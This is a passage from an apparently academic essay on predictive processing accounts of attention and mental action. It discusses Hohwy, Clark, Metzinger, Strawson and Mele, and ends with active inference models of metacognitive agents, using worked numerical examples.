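Hohwy answers that voluntary attention is an action that changes the precision of the signal. A viewer who expects precise signals from the ball game turns up the gain on them. The stronger signals stand out better from background noise, so the expectation comes true. For example, suppose the signal enters the brain with noise of variance 1, and later processing adds noise of variance 3. The total variance is 4, so the precision is 0.25. If the brain doubles the signal before the later noise enters, that noise counts for only a quarter as much. The total variance falls to 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, and the precision rises to 0.57. It can never exceed 1, because amplification also magnifies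 the noise that came in with the signal.

Ransom and colleagues accept that such expectations can fulfil themselves, but object that this is equally true for both films. If the viewer turned up either the ball game or the hand game, its signals would become more precise. Since both conditional expectations always hold, neither explains why the viewer turns up the ball game now. A rule such as "attend to what you decide to attend to" would not help, because the theory is supposed to explain the decision.

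A defender could reply that self-fulfilling expectations do not stay balanced for long. If the expected precision of the ball game rises slightly by chance, its gain goes up, its signals become more precise, and the expectation rises further. This might explain an idle choice between the films, but not why viewers can switch when they want to, since their desire, rather than chance, then determines which expectation rises. The argument therefore succeeds against Hohwy's claim that attention is nothing but the optimisation of precision. Attention may still work through precision-weighting once something else has determined the choice.

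### Desires as predictions

Clark (2017), in *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, replies that the objection traces voluntary attention to unanalysed desires when it should trace it to changes in belief. In predictive processing, a desire is a currently false prediction that the system acts to make true. Any circumstances that would make a person want to attend to something can equally make them predict that they will attend to it. A viewer bored with the clapping might begin to predict that they will follow the ball game, and this prediction would raise the expected precision of signals from the game. *Beyond desire* (2020) develops the idea by describing desires as webs of prior "beliefs", so that a single kind of state plays the roles of both belief and desire.

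We can test this reply by asking why the viewer switched at that moment. An ordinary explanation is that they were bored and so wanted a change, whereas Clark's is that they were bored and so predicted one. His explanation is not circular, because the boredom came before the prediction, and it is no less complete than the ordinary one. Clark thus shows that predictive processing can describe a voluntary choice. But his explanation makes no use of evidence about how reliable the films are. It describes how the choice takes effect and relies on boredom to explain the choice itself.

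Ransom and Fazelpour object that predictive processing is general enough for theorists to restate almost any explanation in its terms after the fact. They want a model that yields new predictions. One test would be to blur the ball film by different amounts and see whether viewers' ability to switch to it declines in the way the equations for precision imply.

They also argue that covert attention lacks the kind of error that drives bodily action. When someone reaches for a cup of tea, the signals from their arm supply that error. When they keep their eyes on a page and shift their attention to a lamp at the edge of their vision, no limb is out of place. The lamp is already in view, so there may be no visual error either. The only false prediction is "I am attending to the lamp." So the account of arm movements does not carry over to attention unchanged. A system could register an error about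 its own attentional state if it predicted that state, but this would require a model of its own attention, which moving an arm does not.

### Searching for a feature

Treating desires as predictions also causes difficulties when a person is looking for something. Ransom and Fazelpour, in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, give the example of searching for lost keys. The system cannot expect precise signals from the right place, because it does not know where the keys are. Suppose it applies the hypothesis "this is my set of keys" to everything in view and gives a high weight to the resulting errors. A book fits the hypothesis much worse than the keys, so it produces a larger error, and attention would go to the book. The hypothesis "this is not my set of keys" would reverse the result, but it seems contrived, and it is unclear how the visual system would represent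 a negation.

Howard Bowman and colleagues had raised the related problem that a reader can find the nearest word in bold without knowing where it is, so it seems that attention must find the word before precision can increase at its location. Clark answered that the brain can adjust precision at several levels. When someone looks for a four-leaf clover, the brain increases the gain on cells that respond to its shape, wherever in the visual field it appears. Once these cells provisionally detect a clover, the person looks at that spot, and precision increases there too. Ransom and Fazelpour reply that provisional detection must itself work through prediction errors, so things that are not clovers should still attract more attention.

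Whether a higher gain makes the keys stand out depends on what the system predicts during the search. Suppose some cells register how silvery each patch of the scene is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The keys score 0.9 and a book scores 0.1. If the system predicts a score of 1 everywhere, the errors are 0.1 for the keys and 0.9 for the book, so a higher gain makes the book stand out. If it predicts an ordinary table with a score of 0.1, which doesn't require predicting that the keys are absent, the errors are 0.8 for the keys and 0 for the book, so a higher gain makes the keys stand out.

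The search therefore works if the visual cells predict the ordinary table. On Clark's account of desire, however, the system also predicts that it will find the keys. A defender can assign these predictions to different levels, or say that one concerns the present and the other the future. This is reasonable, but it means a high weight on key-like features is not enough to guide the search. The system also has to keep the desire to see the keys separate from the prediction of what it will see now.

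Ransom and Fazelpour compare this account with Jeremy Wolfe's Guided Search model from 1994. In that model, expecting a target activates maps of its features, such as colour and shape. The brain combines these into a single map of locations, in which the most promising locations are the most active. Turning up the gain on those features would have much the same effect, so success at finding keys is not evidence for the precision theory in particular. The two theories differ in that Wolfe's maps send on information about where a feature is, whereas predictive processing allows only errors to travel upwards.

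### Attention to what matters

In *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020) discuss attention attracted by reward or punishment. They imagine someone who walks their dog past the same house every day. One morning a large Doberman rushes at the fence, barking. From then on, the person watches the fence whenever they pass, even though the Doberman is rarely there. Experiments show similar effects. For example, features that people have learned to associate with a reward still attract attention after the rewards stop.

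Ransom and colleagues argue that because the dog is unlikely to be there, the expected precision is low, and the precision theory wrongly implies that the person should not attend. This confuses an improbable event with an unreliable signal. In daylight, one look at the yard shows almost for certain whether the dog is there. Their example of a task in which pressing a button sometimes brings a reward has the same problem. They suggest that people would form high precision expectations if the reward came 90% of the time and low ones if it came 1% of the time. But someone who never expects the 1% reward will almost always be right. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the 90% reward and 0.0099 for the 1% reward, so the precisions, which are the inverses of these variances, are about 11 and 101.

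Ransom and colleagues' conclusion still holds if only the stakes change. They suppose that the 1% reward is $1000, which would plausibly make people attend closely. People would probably attend less closely for $1 at the same odds. Precision doesn't explain this difference, because the signals are equally reliable in both cases and there is just as much to learn about whether the reward will come.

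Ransom and colleagues suggest that expected utility could explain it. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, if there is a 2% chance that the Doberman is in the yard, and being caught unprepared is 40 units worse than being ready, looking prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 units. If the effort of a glance lowers utility by only 0.2 units, looking is worthwhile. If the dog were a poodle and being unprepared were only 5 units worse, looking would prevent an average loss of 0.1 units, so it would not be worth the effort.

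Ransom and colleagues also examine three attempts to explain emotion within predictive processing. Mark Miller and Andy Clark propose that pathways deep in the brain adjust expected precision to amplify weak signals that matter to the organism. Ransom and colleagues reply that a brain can amplify a signal because it is important, without representing it as reliable. Anil Seth explains emotions as predictions about the internal state of the body. But a person who does not expect the Doberman has no reason to expect a racing heart either. Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli identify negative feelings with rising free energy, which makes the system give more weight to its errors. This suggests that pleasant things should attract less attention, but the $1000 reward is a counterexample.

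The reply to Miller and Clark matters most because it applies to any theory in which value acts through precision. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing*, for instance, proposes that affect modulates the estimation of precision, so that people experience their surroundings through their desires. This may well describe what happens in the brain, but if the same signal receives a higher precision only because more money is at stake, that precision no longer measures reliability.

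Active inference can also represent the stakes as preferences over outcomes. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* gives its simulated agent a preference of 2 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one. These values are logarithms of probabilities, so the agent prefers the right answer as if it were about 400 times as probable as the wrong one. These preferences make the agent gather evidence before it answers. Ransom and colleagues object that equating value with probability fails when an outcome matters a great deal but is unlikely. The models can avoid this problem by keeping the agent's preferences separate from its beliefs about what will happen. The person passing the fence can then strongly prefer not to be startled and also believe that the dog is probably away. But on this account the stakes affect which policy (course of action) the agent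 selects, and precision does not have to change.

Ransom and colleagues propose testing whether value affects attention independently of expected precision by varying the size of a reward separately from the reliability of a cue. They note that studies of attention in predictive processing have usually kept cue reliability constant. They also cite an experiment in which larger rewards made perceptual representations more precise, and take it as a sign that reward controls gain independently. A defender of the precision theory could reply that the rewards acted by raising expected precision. The proposed experiment would have to measure expected precision separately to decide between these readings.

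### Precision and salience

Parr and Friston's *Attention or salience?* (2019) avoids some of these problems by giving precision a narrower role. It distinguishes attentional gain, which depends on precision, from salience, or expected information gain. Anil Meera and colleagues explain that attention concerns the data a system has now, while salience concerns the data it might collect next. A person can change the gain on a signal without moving their eyes, but needs salience to decide where to look. After someone checks a watch, its salience drops and their eyes move on, although its precision stays the same.

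This distinction conflicts with the premotor theory of attention, according to which a covert shift of attention is an eye movement that the brain prepares but does not carry out. It also suggests another reason to switch between Neisser and Becklen's films. A viewer who has followed the hand game for a minute may be less certain about the ball game, and could therefore learn more from it. But information gain would always draw the viewer to the film they had neglected, and people can also choose to stay with the one they know better, so it settles only some of the choices that precision leaves open.

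Salience depends on precision, because an unreliable signal provides little information. When dark and light are equally likely, a glimpse that is right 80% of the time has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. Doubling the exponent ζ makes the system treat the glimpse as right 94% of the time, which raises the expected gain to 0.68 bits, while setting ζ to zero reduces the gain to zero.

*Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* uses this connection to rejoin the two. Its simulated agent faces a grid of four covered squares. The top right square hides a colour and the bottom left a shape, and a cue tells the agent which to report. If the task is to report the colour but the agent expects both signals to be precise, it is equally likely to look at either of these squares first. In one run it uncovered the shape, then the colour, and then answered.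 When the rule instead sets the expected precision of shapes to zero, the agent expects to learn nothing from the shape, so it goes directly to the colour and answers one step sooner.

Anil Meera and colleagues propose that the brain also coordinates the two in time, through a rhythm of 3 to 8 cycles per second. Precision would be high while the eyes rest on something and low while they jump to the next place. The low phase would help explain why the world seems still when people move their eyes but appears to shift when they press gently on the side of one eye. They cite evidence that perception and eye movements follow such rhythms, but present the link to precision as a hypothesis. Their simulations, which concern robots, test whether adjusting precision is useful rather than whether brains do it this way.

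### Estimate or choice

The theory that attention is the estimation of precision faces a dilemma. If the system estimates precision from evidence, the result does not seem to be up to the agent. Preferring the ball game does not make its film clearer. If the agent can choose the precision, it no longer seems to be an estimate, because the viewer has no evidence that favours either film. Rorot's point that precisions are the system's own estimates does not resolve this, because people also make their own estimates of tomorrow's weather but cannot set them as they please.

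The agent in the colour and shape task illustrates the second possibility. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* acknowledges that the agent's model treats shapes as uninformative, although they are precise in the simulated world. This false belief saves the agent a step, but if the agent saw the shape while reporting colours and the rule then changed, its belief about the shape would be no better than before it looked.

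The best solution starts from the fact that a signal's reliability depends on what it is used to estimate. Suppose a thermometer outside a window has a precision of 1 as a guide to the outdoor temperature. The difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures has a known average, but varies around it with a variance of 25. As a guide to the indoor temperature, the thermometer therefore has a variance of 1 + 25 = 26 and a precision of about 0.04. Someone who stops wondering whether to take a coat and starts wondering whether to light the fire should change the precision of the reading from 1 to about 0.04. They can choose which question to consider, but not which precision is correct for it.

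The same reasoning applies to the films. The ball film is good evidence about the number of passes but no evidence about the number of claps. If the viewer decides to count passes, a high precision for the ball film becomes correct. If the film then blurs, the correct precision falls, whatever the viewer wants. The agent controls the precision by deciding what to find out, but the precision is still an estimate that can be right or wrong. The agent in the colour and shape task would not need a false belief either. It could accept that the shape square is a perfect guide to the shape and still give it no weight, because the square carries no information about the colour.

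This solution works best when the person has a definite task. It is less clear what someone is trying to find out when they attend to a fingernail on a whim. A defender could say the person wants to know how it looks or feels. But if every act of attention comes with such a question, "choosing a question" may be just another name for attending.

The solution also requires abandoning Hohwy's claim that attention is nothing but the optimisation of precision, because something other than precision has to determine the question. In active inference, the natural candidates are the agent's preferences and the information it expects to gain, which together determine its choice of policy. In the colour and shape model, the agent does not yet choose the question, because a cue sets its task.

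## What makes an internal event an action

Choosing what to find out and weighting signals to suit count as covert action only if the agent does them. Many mental events merely happen to people. *Mental Action*, Peacocke's survey of the philosophical debate, contrasts things people do, such as adding 67 and 78 or recalling a birthday party, with things that happen to them, such as forgetting to do the dishes or "hearing" the same song over and over in imagination. Peacocke also distinguishes mental action, which the whole person does, from mental activity, which may involve only part of the mind. When the visual system binds several features into one object, for example, the person does not control the process and may be unaware of it. She reports that philosophers no longer seriously dispute that mental actions exist but still disagree about how many there are.

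### Strawson's case for waiting

The philosopher Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, argues that there are very few mental actions. Someone who wants to solve a problem can prepare by setting their mind to it and keeping their attention on it. These preparations are actions in his view, but the rest of thinking is waiting for content to arrive. The thinker is like someone throwing a ball, who controls the throw but not the flight. A person can decide to imagine a pink elephant, but then has to wait for the picture to appear. Strawson extends the point to decisions, describing choice as a "distinctively rational reflex" (quoted by Wu in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*).

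The argument depends on what it means to control a thought, and *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) examines several possible meanings. If control requires knowing the exact result in advance, nobody controls a calculation, because a person who could aim at the thought "24" would have no need to divide 288 by 12. But people often do have control if it only requires that their decision cause the result. The decision starts a process that produces the answer, much as switching on a washing machine causes the clothes to tumble in one particular way.

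Strawson's best option is to require direct control. He says people can make a thought occur only by doing something else. Seli replies that this requirement is too strict, and that people lack such control even over the preparations that Strawson accepts as actions. Active inference provides another reason to reject the requirement. In Adams and colleagues' account of movement, the system sends down a prediction and reflexes in the spinal cord produce the movement. If an automatic process between intention and result ruled out action, raising an arm would not be an action either. But a person can correct an arm's movement while it is under way, which they cannot do with a thrown ball. Strawson's comparison therefore works only for thoughts that a person cannot steer once they have begun.

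Strawson also reports that thinking feels to him like waiting. Seli suspects that Strawson's beliefs about agency shape this feeling. People usually perceive the interval between a voluntary movement and its effect as shorter than it is, and in an experiment Seli cites, this shortening was weaker in people who had read essays against free will. The experiment concerned bodily movement, so it only makes Seli's suspicion plausible.

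Another experiment he cites shows the opposite mistake. Two people moved a cursor together around a screen of pictured objects, and one of them, working with the experimenters, sometimes forced it to stop. The other person rated a forced stop on an object as more intended if they had heard that object's name shortly beforehand. People can apparently feel they did something they did not do, so feelings of agency are weak evidence for either side.

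### Bringing thoughts about

In *Mental action*, Mele (2009) defends a wider class of mental actions with the example of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". Perhaps nobody can, strictly speaking, try to think of seven such names. But a person can try to bring it about that they think of them, and can succeed by keeping their attention on the task and silently counting as "goat", "gorilla" and five others occur to them.

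Strawson could accept that the attending, and perhaps the counting, is an action. Seli notes that Strawson also allows such efforts to be partial causes of the thoughts that follow. Strawson and Mele still disagree about whether bringing the names to mind is something the person did. Mele's answer fits how people describe bodily action, as when they say that a gardener grows tomatoes by planting and watering, even though the plants do the growing.

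Some thoughts may not need such indirect methods. According to *forms of being active* (2010), Brian O'Shaughnessy treats remembering a name as an effect of trying, but finds no comparable gap between trying and succeeding when people talk to themselves silently. If he is right, inner speech is closer to the kind of action that Strawson thinks is rare.

Joëlle Proust (2001), in *A plea for mental acts*, defines mental action as reaching a desired mental state by monitoring one's own mental processes. She defends this definition against two objections. The first is Gilbert Ryle's argument that mental acts lead to an infinite regress, because if an act has to come from an earlier mental act, that earlier act seems to need another before it. The second, which Proust calls the access puzzle, is that the mind would already have to know how to reach a result it does not yet have.

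Monitoring helps with the access puzzle. A person trying to remember a name does not have it yet, but can often tell that "Martin" is wrong and keep searching. Proust's later chapter *Mental acts as natural kinds* holds that error signals and doubts about oneself motivate mental acts, and that most mental acts involve no feeling of intending. This also suggests a reply to Ryle. If a doubt about whether the oven is off can prompt someone to search their memory, they don't first have to perform an act of deciding to search. Proust also holds that an agent can perform a mental act without being able to refer to itself.

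Peacocke classes Mele and Proust as causal theorists, who define actions by their causes, and objects that the right cause is not enough. In an example from Donald Davidson, a climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention makes him so nervous that his hands slip from the rope. His intention caused the fall, but he did not drop his partner intentionally. Similarly, a person might decide to picture an accident and find the decision so upsetting that the picture comes to mind involuntarily. Both cases lack guidance. Someone who silently recites a pledge keeps the words in mind as a standard and corrects any slip. Proust's monitoring can provide this kind of correction, though Peacocke doubts that causes alone explain why the words count as a standard.

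### Metzinger's problem for predictive processing

In *The Problem of Mental Action*, Metzinger (2017) asks how predictive processing could explain such guidance. In active inference, a person moves by predicting the sensations of a movement, and the body cancels the resulting error by making that movement. Mental action involves no bodily movement that could change sensory input. Someone who does a sum while lying still may have the same sensations afterwards as before. Active inference therefore seems to have no sensory error to cancel.

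Metzinger distinguishes actions from behaviours, though both have goals and both can fail. In an action, a conscious representation of the goal plays a central causal role, and the agent can suspend or stop what they are doing. Actions also typically come with a sense of effort and of being in charge. A behaviour runs more or less automatically and can have a purpose without any conscious goal. His main example of mental behaviour is mind wandering, in which thoughts drift away from the task. An action can turn into a behaviour without the person noticing, as when someone starts a daydream on purpose and then loses control of it.

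He describes mental autonomy as having four parts: imposing rules on one's own mental behaviour, choosing a goal and sticking to it, letting reasons guide the process, and being able to inhibit, suspend or end it. The last, which he calls veto control, is the most important. People lack it while their minds wander, and he estimates that they have mental autonomy for only about a third of their conscious lives. Veto control could come in degrees. A person would have a degree of control of 0.3 in a situation where they suppress 30 out of 100 spontaneous impulses.

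According to Metzinger, mental actions typically have epistemic goals, which means the agent learns something new if they succeed. Examples are seeing an object in more detail, knowing the sum of 2 and 3, and reaching a valid conclusion. But Peacocke's examples of mental actions include soothing oneself with memories of the beach, which is hard to describe as an attempt to learn anything. Metzinger suggests that most apparent exceptions are really searches for information, and he leaves any that are not outside his account. Epistemic goals are therefore more useful for describing the cases he wants to explain than for defining mental action.

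He proposes that mental action is the predictive control of effective connectivity. In neuroscience, effective connectivity is the influence that activity in one part of the brain has on activity in another. Dynamic causal modelling, which Kok and colleagues applied to their scans, estimates this influence. Effective connectivity can change while the anatomy stays the same. Suppose the activity of region C is 0.8 times that of region A plus 0.2 times that of region B. If the two numbers swap, B becomes the main influence on C, though no new fibres have grown. Changing the expected precision of signals is one way to change effective connectivity, as Clark's account of rerouting implies.

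The control is predictive because the system selects these changes based on the knowledge it expects to gain. For example, someone adding 2 and 3 would predict a state in which they know the sum, and would let stored arithmetic influence their thinking more than traffic noise does. Metzinger proposes that mind wandering keeps producing possible thoughts, and that mental action consists in seizing one and pursuing it under control. This fits Strawson's observation that thoughts arrive unbidden, but it gives the agent more to do once they arrive.

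Metzinger thinks that a conscious model of oneself as a knowing agent, which he calls the epistemic agent model, accompanies this control and may help produce it. His account contains no equations or simulations, and he calls for computational models that would yield testable predictions. He does not claim to have solved the problem, and he concedes that the stream of wandering thoughts may explain how deliberate thinking starts but not how voluntary attention does. Ryle's regress returns if each shift in precision needs an earlier shift to start it.

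### What the agent controls in attending

In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), Hohwy describes voluntary attention as a slightly unusual action, in which people change their relation to the world by increasing sensory gain in one region of space. Metzinger agrees with the general idea but corrects two details. Attending changes the system's relation to its internal model of the world, and the gain increases in a region of the system's own processing rather than a region of external space. People can attend even when there is no external object to attend to, as when they attend to the images they see while falling asleep or to the scenery of a lucid dream.

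Metzinger then applies the distinction between a signal's precision and its expected precision. Attending is a mental action because the agent controls the expected precision. For example, a listener can turn up the gain on a voice that is too faint to follow, though the signal may remain just as unreliable.

These corrections explain how attention can be internal, but attention still affects what a person learns about the world. Someone who follows one voice at a party changes their internal model and so learns more about what that speaker is saying. The expectation can also make the signal inside the brain more precise, if the brain amplifies the signal before later noise enters. The agent controls the expectation first, and sometimes controls the signal's precision through it.

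*M-Autonomy* (2018), a commentary on an earlier paper by Metzinger, proposes how this control might begin. To start moving an arm, a system has to give little weight to the evidence that the arm is still. Similarly, to switch attention from one thought to another, it would have to represent itself as already attending to the second thought and give less weight to the evidence that it is attending to the first. This supplies the error that Ransom and Fazelpour found missing in covert attention, provided that the system has a model of its own attention. But the mental action then begins with a false representation of oneself. *M-Autonomy* therefore questions whether mental autonomy can rest on an accurate model of oneself as a knowing agent.

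That conclusion is too strong if the system can keep its goals separate from its beliefs about the present. A person can represent attending to the second thought as a goal while correctly representing that they are attending to the first.

### Leaving the rented flat

Pezzulo (2018), in *The Problem of Mental Action*, a commentary with the same title as Metzinger's paper, treats mental actions as policies that compete with bodily ones. He imagines someone leaving a rented flat who has to leave the keys inside and can't get back in once the door closes. They can close the door at once, check in their mind whether they have packed everything, or walk through the rooms again. The mental check and the walk both reduce uncertainty about the luggage, but the mental check is usually faster and more likely to miss something.

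Some invented numbers show how the choice could work. Suppose a mental check takes 1 minute and catches 60% of forgotten items, while a walk through the rooms takes 5 minutes and catches 95%. If there is a 10% chance of having forgotten something, and recovering it later would take 100 minutes, the expected loss with a mental check is 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 5 minutes. Ignoring the time it takes to pick up an item, the three policies compare as follows:

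| Situation | Close the door | Mental check | Walk through the rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, 100 minutes to recover | 10 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 10% chance, 300 minutes to recover | 30 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 0.5% chance, 100 minutes to recover | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.03 |

The mental check is best in the first situation, the walk in the second, and closing the door in the third. An agent in active inference would face the same trade-off, but it would compare expected information and preferred outcomes rather than minutes.

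This answers part of Metzinger's problem. An agent can weigh an internal operation against a bodily action by comparing their expected effects on its uncertainty, even if the internal operation has no motor output. But a mental check can only use what the person has already taken in, while walking through the rooms can reveal a charger they never noticed.

Pezzulo acknowledges that the proposal requires the agent to have a model of its own inference and beliefs, so that it can predict how a mental check would change them and whether the check would be worth the time. He does not build such a model, though other researchers have since built formal models of control over precision.

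### Five cases

These accounts provide several possible criteria for covert action. They agree on some ordinary cases and diverge on others:

| Case | Does the agent select it for a goal? | Is the goal conscious? | Can the agent stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loud noise captures attention | No | No | Not the initial shift |
| Listening to one voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A tune stuck in the head | No | No | Only indirectly |
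| Recalling a name | The search, yes | Yes | The search, but not always the arrival |
| Adding 2 and 3 | Yes, if the agent takes up the question | Usually | Hardly |

Having one's attention caught by a loud noise is not an action on any of these accounts. In Feldman and Friston's model, a sudden strong signal raises expected precision without any choice of policy. Listening to one voice can involve the same rise in expected precision, yet even Strawson counts maintaining attention as something people do. Whether a change in expected precision is a covert action therefore depends on what produces and maintains it.

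A tune stuck in someone's head is a problem for the view that being able to stop a mental event makes it an action. A person usually can't silence the tune directly, which would make it a mental behaviour, but they might get rid of it by reading something difficult. If indirect stopping counts as veto control, the tune passes Metzinger's central test, although nobody would say the person is playing it on purpose. If indirect stopping doesn't count, it is unclear why bringing a name to mind indirectly should count as an action. Being able to stop an event is also not enough to make it an action. Some people can suppress a sneeze, but when they let one happen, they still haven't set out to sneeze.

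Strawson and Mele disagree most clearly about recalling someone's name. Both count the search as an action, since the person keeps their attention on the task and tries cues, such as where the two met. Strawson counts the name's arrival as a mere event, while Mele can say that the person brought it about. Mele's description is convincing when the cues lead to the name, but less convincing when the person gives up and the name occurs to them an hour later. The earlier effort may have helped cause this, but the person was no longer guiding their recall.

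Adding 2 and 3, which looks like the simplest mental action of the five, can be a controlled process for one person and almost a reflex for another. Knowing the sum is one of Metzinger's examples of an epistemic goal, but a practised adult who hears the question usually has the answer before they could stop it, so taking up the question may be the only part that passes the test. A child who counts up from 2 can stop at 4. Seli's example of dividing 1216 by 8 is more like the child's sum, because the person goes through several steps and can check or abandon them before reaching 152.

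### Conscious goals or control

The table does not test the disagreement over whether a mental action needs a conscious goal, because when the agent selects a process for a goal in these cases, the goal is usually conscious too. For example, suppose a driver who is deep in conversation approaches a familiar junction. Their attention shifts to the side road, more strongly at the hour when children leave school, and returns to the road ahead when a sign shows that the side road is closed. The driver has no conscious goal of watching the side road, so on Metzinger's definition this is mental behaviour. On an account like Proust's, it could be an action, because it serves what the driver is trying to do and responds to error.

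The best reason to require a conscious goal is that control is too common to make an event an action by itself. The eyes adapt to the dark through error-correcting processes, and nobody regards this as an action. Metzinger argues that conscious representation makes a goal available throughout the system, for introspection and for the flexible control of behaviour. That would explain why an action belongs to the whole person. But the explanation relies on the goal being widely available, which a theorist can specify without mentioning how anything feels.

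The requirement is weaker still because Metzinger himself leaves open whether the conscious model of oneself as a knower produces control or is only a by-product. If it is a by-product, the agent would choose, correct and stop exactly as before without it. The word "action" would then mark a difference in experience, and the cursor experiment suggests that people can have the experience without the control.

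Control makes an internal process an action if the system as a whole can start the process for the sake of an expected result, redirect it when the goal changes, and stop it when it is no longer useful. Adaptation to the dark fails this test because changing one's plans does not alter it. The driver's attention, deliberate listening and the search for a name all pass. Covert action in this sense requires a system to predict how an internal operation would change its own state and to select the operation for that reason, but it does not require a conscious goal.

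## Models of systems that act on their own beliefs

An agent choosing between a mental check and a walk through the flat has to predict what each would do to its own beliefs. In *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021) simulated an agent with part of this ability. It tries to keep its attention on a task, drifts off, notices the drift, and returns. They count the return as a mental action because the agent selects it as a policy, just as agents in other active inference models select where to look.

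*'Seeing the Dark'* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) had already linked introspective attention and implicit mental action to expected precision. The 2021 model adds levels that represent and control that precision. *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation* (Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues) calls this property parametric depth, which a generative model has if it can form beliefs about the parameters of its own modelling. A model can be hierarchical without having parametric depth. In reading, for example, a higher level predicts a word, and the level below uses that prediction to predict the letters. A reader who thinks "my eyes are tired, so I may be misreading these letters" has a different kind of belief, about how far to trust the reading itself.

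### Perception, attention and awareness of attention

Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe the simulated agent performing an auditory oddball task, in which a listener hears a run of similar tones with an occasional odd one. The agent's first level infers which kind of tone it heard. The second infers whether the agent is focused or distracted, and this attentional state sets the precision of the first level's evidence. The third infers how aware the agent is of its own attention, and sets the precision of the second level's evidence. The second level's data are the first level's inferences, according to *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023).

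Some invented numbers show how the levels interact. Suppose one tone in five is odd, and a tone sounds like the kind it is 80% of the time. An odd-sounding tone then favours "odd" over "ordinary" by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. The exponent ζ from the earlier models raises this ratio to a power. Suppose focus sets ζ to 2, which makes the ratio 16 to 1, and distraction sets it to 0.5, which makes it 2 to 1. The odds of an odd tone were 1 to 4 beforehand, so after the sound they are:

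focused: 1/4 × 16 = 4, a belief of 80%

distracted: 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, a belief of 33%

The focused agent concludes that the tone was odd. The distracted agent hears the same sound and goes on believing that it was ordinary.

The second level works in the same way, but it infers whether the agent is focused or distracted. Suppose the first level's inferences look clear 80% of the time when the agent is focused and vague 80% of the time when it is distracted. The agent has just become distracted but is still 90% sure that it is focused, and it now gets a run of vague readings. High awareness sets the exponent for these readings to 1, and low awareness sets it to 0.5.

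| Vague readings so far | Belief in being distracted, high awareness | Belief in being distracted, low awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | 18% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 88% | 47% |
| 4 | 97% | 64% |

With low awareness, the agent needs four readings to reach the belief it would otherwise reach after two. Whyte and colleagues report that the simulated agent likewise stays distracted for longer when its awareness is low.

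### Choosing to return

Once the agent suspects that it is distracted, it has to decide what to do about it. In active inference, agents compare policies by their expected free energy, which extends free energy to observations that they have not yet made. Whyte and colleagues divide it into three parts:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the gap between the outcomes the agent expects under a policy and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state that produced them. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the parameters of its own model. The agent favours the policy with the lowest G.

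Suppose the agent can stay in its present attentional state or switch to the other one, and its preferred probability of being focused is 0.9. Ambiguity is the same for both policies, because both states produce their typical reading 80% of the time. This example omits novelty and, to keep the sum short, applies risk directly to the attentional states. The risk is the sum of q ln(q/c) over the two states, where q is the probability of each state under a policy and c is its preferred probability.

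While the agent believes there is only a 10% chance that it is distracted, staying has a risk of 0 and switching a risk of 1.76, so it stays. When the belief reaches 64%, staying has a risk of 0.86 and switching a risk of 0.24, so it switches. Its attentional state becomes "focused", the first level's exponent rises to 2, and odd tones become convincing again. Later its attention drifts and the process repeats.

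*Metacognitive Feelings* compares these cycles to those of focused-attention meditation. Lutz and colleagues describe that practice as training people to monitor for distractions, let go of them, and redirect their attention. The correspondence is close, but the designers built most of it into the model. If low awareness weakens the evidence for distraction, the agent will almost inevitably take longer to notice that it is distracted. Sandved-Smith and colleagues presented the simulation as a first step and left fitting the model to behavioural and neural data to later work.

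The model helps with some of the philosophical difficulties. Ransom and Fazelpour objected that a covert shift of attention has no error to drive it. This agent represents its own attention, so it can register the gap between being distracted and the focus it prefers. It correctly infers that it is distracted and selects a policy to change that, so it doesn't need the belief that it is already attending, which *M-Autonomy* proposed.

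It also suggests that Strawson was right about part of the process. The agent does not choose to notice that its mind has wandered, because noticing is an inference from the evidence, but it does choose to bring its attention back.

The dilemma between estimating precision and choosing it also becomes less severe. Focus affects expected precision as fog did in the earlier example, except that the agent can change its focus. The resulting expectation is accurate only if distraction makes the tones less reliable as they pass through the system. If the tones arrive just as clearly when the agent is distracted, it is discounting good evidence.

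### A particle inside a particle

The 2021 model describes one agent doing one task. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, look for a general definition of a system that acts on its own beliefs, and they start from physics. Their "particle" is anything with a Markov blanket, the set of states through which everything inside it interacts with everything outside. With external states η, blanket states b and internal states μ, the condition is:

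P(η, μ | b) = P(η | b) × P(μ | b)

In other words, once the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. Imagine someone in a sealed room whose only contact with the world is a telephone. An observer with a complete record of the line would learn nothing more about the person inside by also watching the people outside. The blanket has sensory states s, which carry influence inwards, and active states a, which carry it outwards. (Strictly, the definitions concern paths, the histories of these states over a period.)

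A particle is cognitive if its internal states encode a belief, meaning a probability distribution, about the outside. The most likely internal states for a given blanket must encode the distribution that the blanket supports. A particle is metacognitive if some of its internal states, μ(2), encode beliefs about other internal states, μ(1), which encode beliefs about the world.

In passive metacognition, the higher-level states can influence the lower-level beliefs only by acting on the outside world through the blanket both levels share. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's example is a person who suddenly can't taste coffee, is surprised, reflects on it and acts accordingly. In active metacognition, a second Markov blanket inside the first separates the higher-level states from the lower-level ones. This inner blanket has its own sensory states s(2) and active states a(2). The result is a particle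 within the particle, and the lower-level states are the inner particle's outside world.

Suppose the lower-level belief is Gaussian, with mean m and precision Π. The inner particle then acts on it in a loop:

1. The lower-level states encode m and Π.
2. The inner sensory states register them.
3. The higher-level states form a belief about them.
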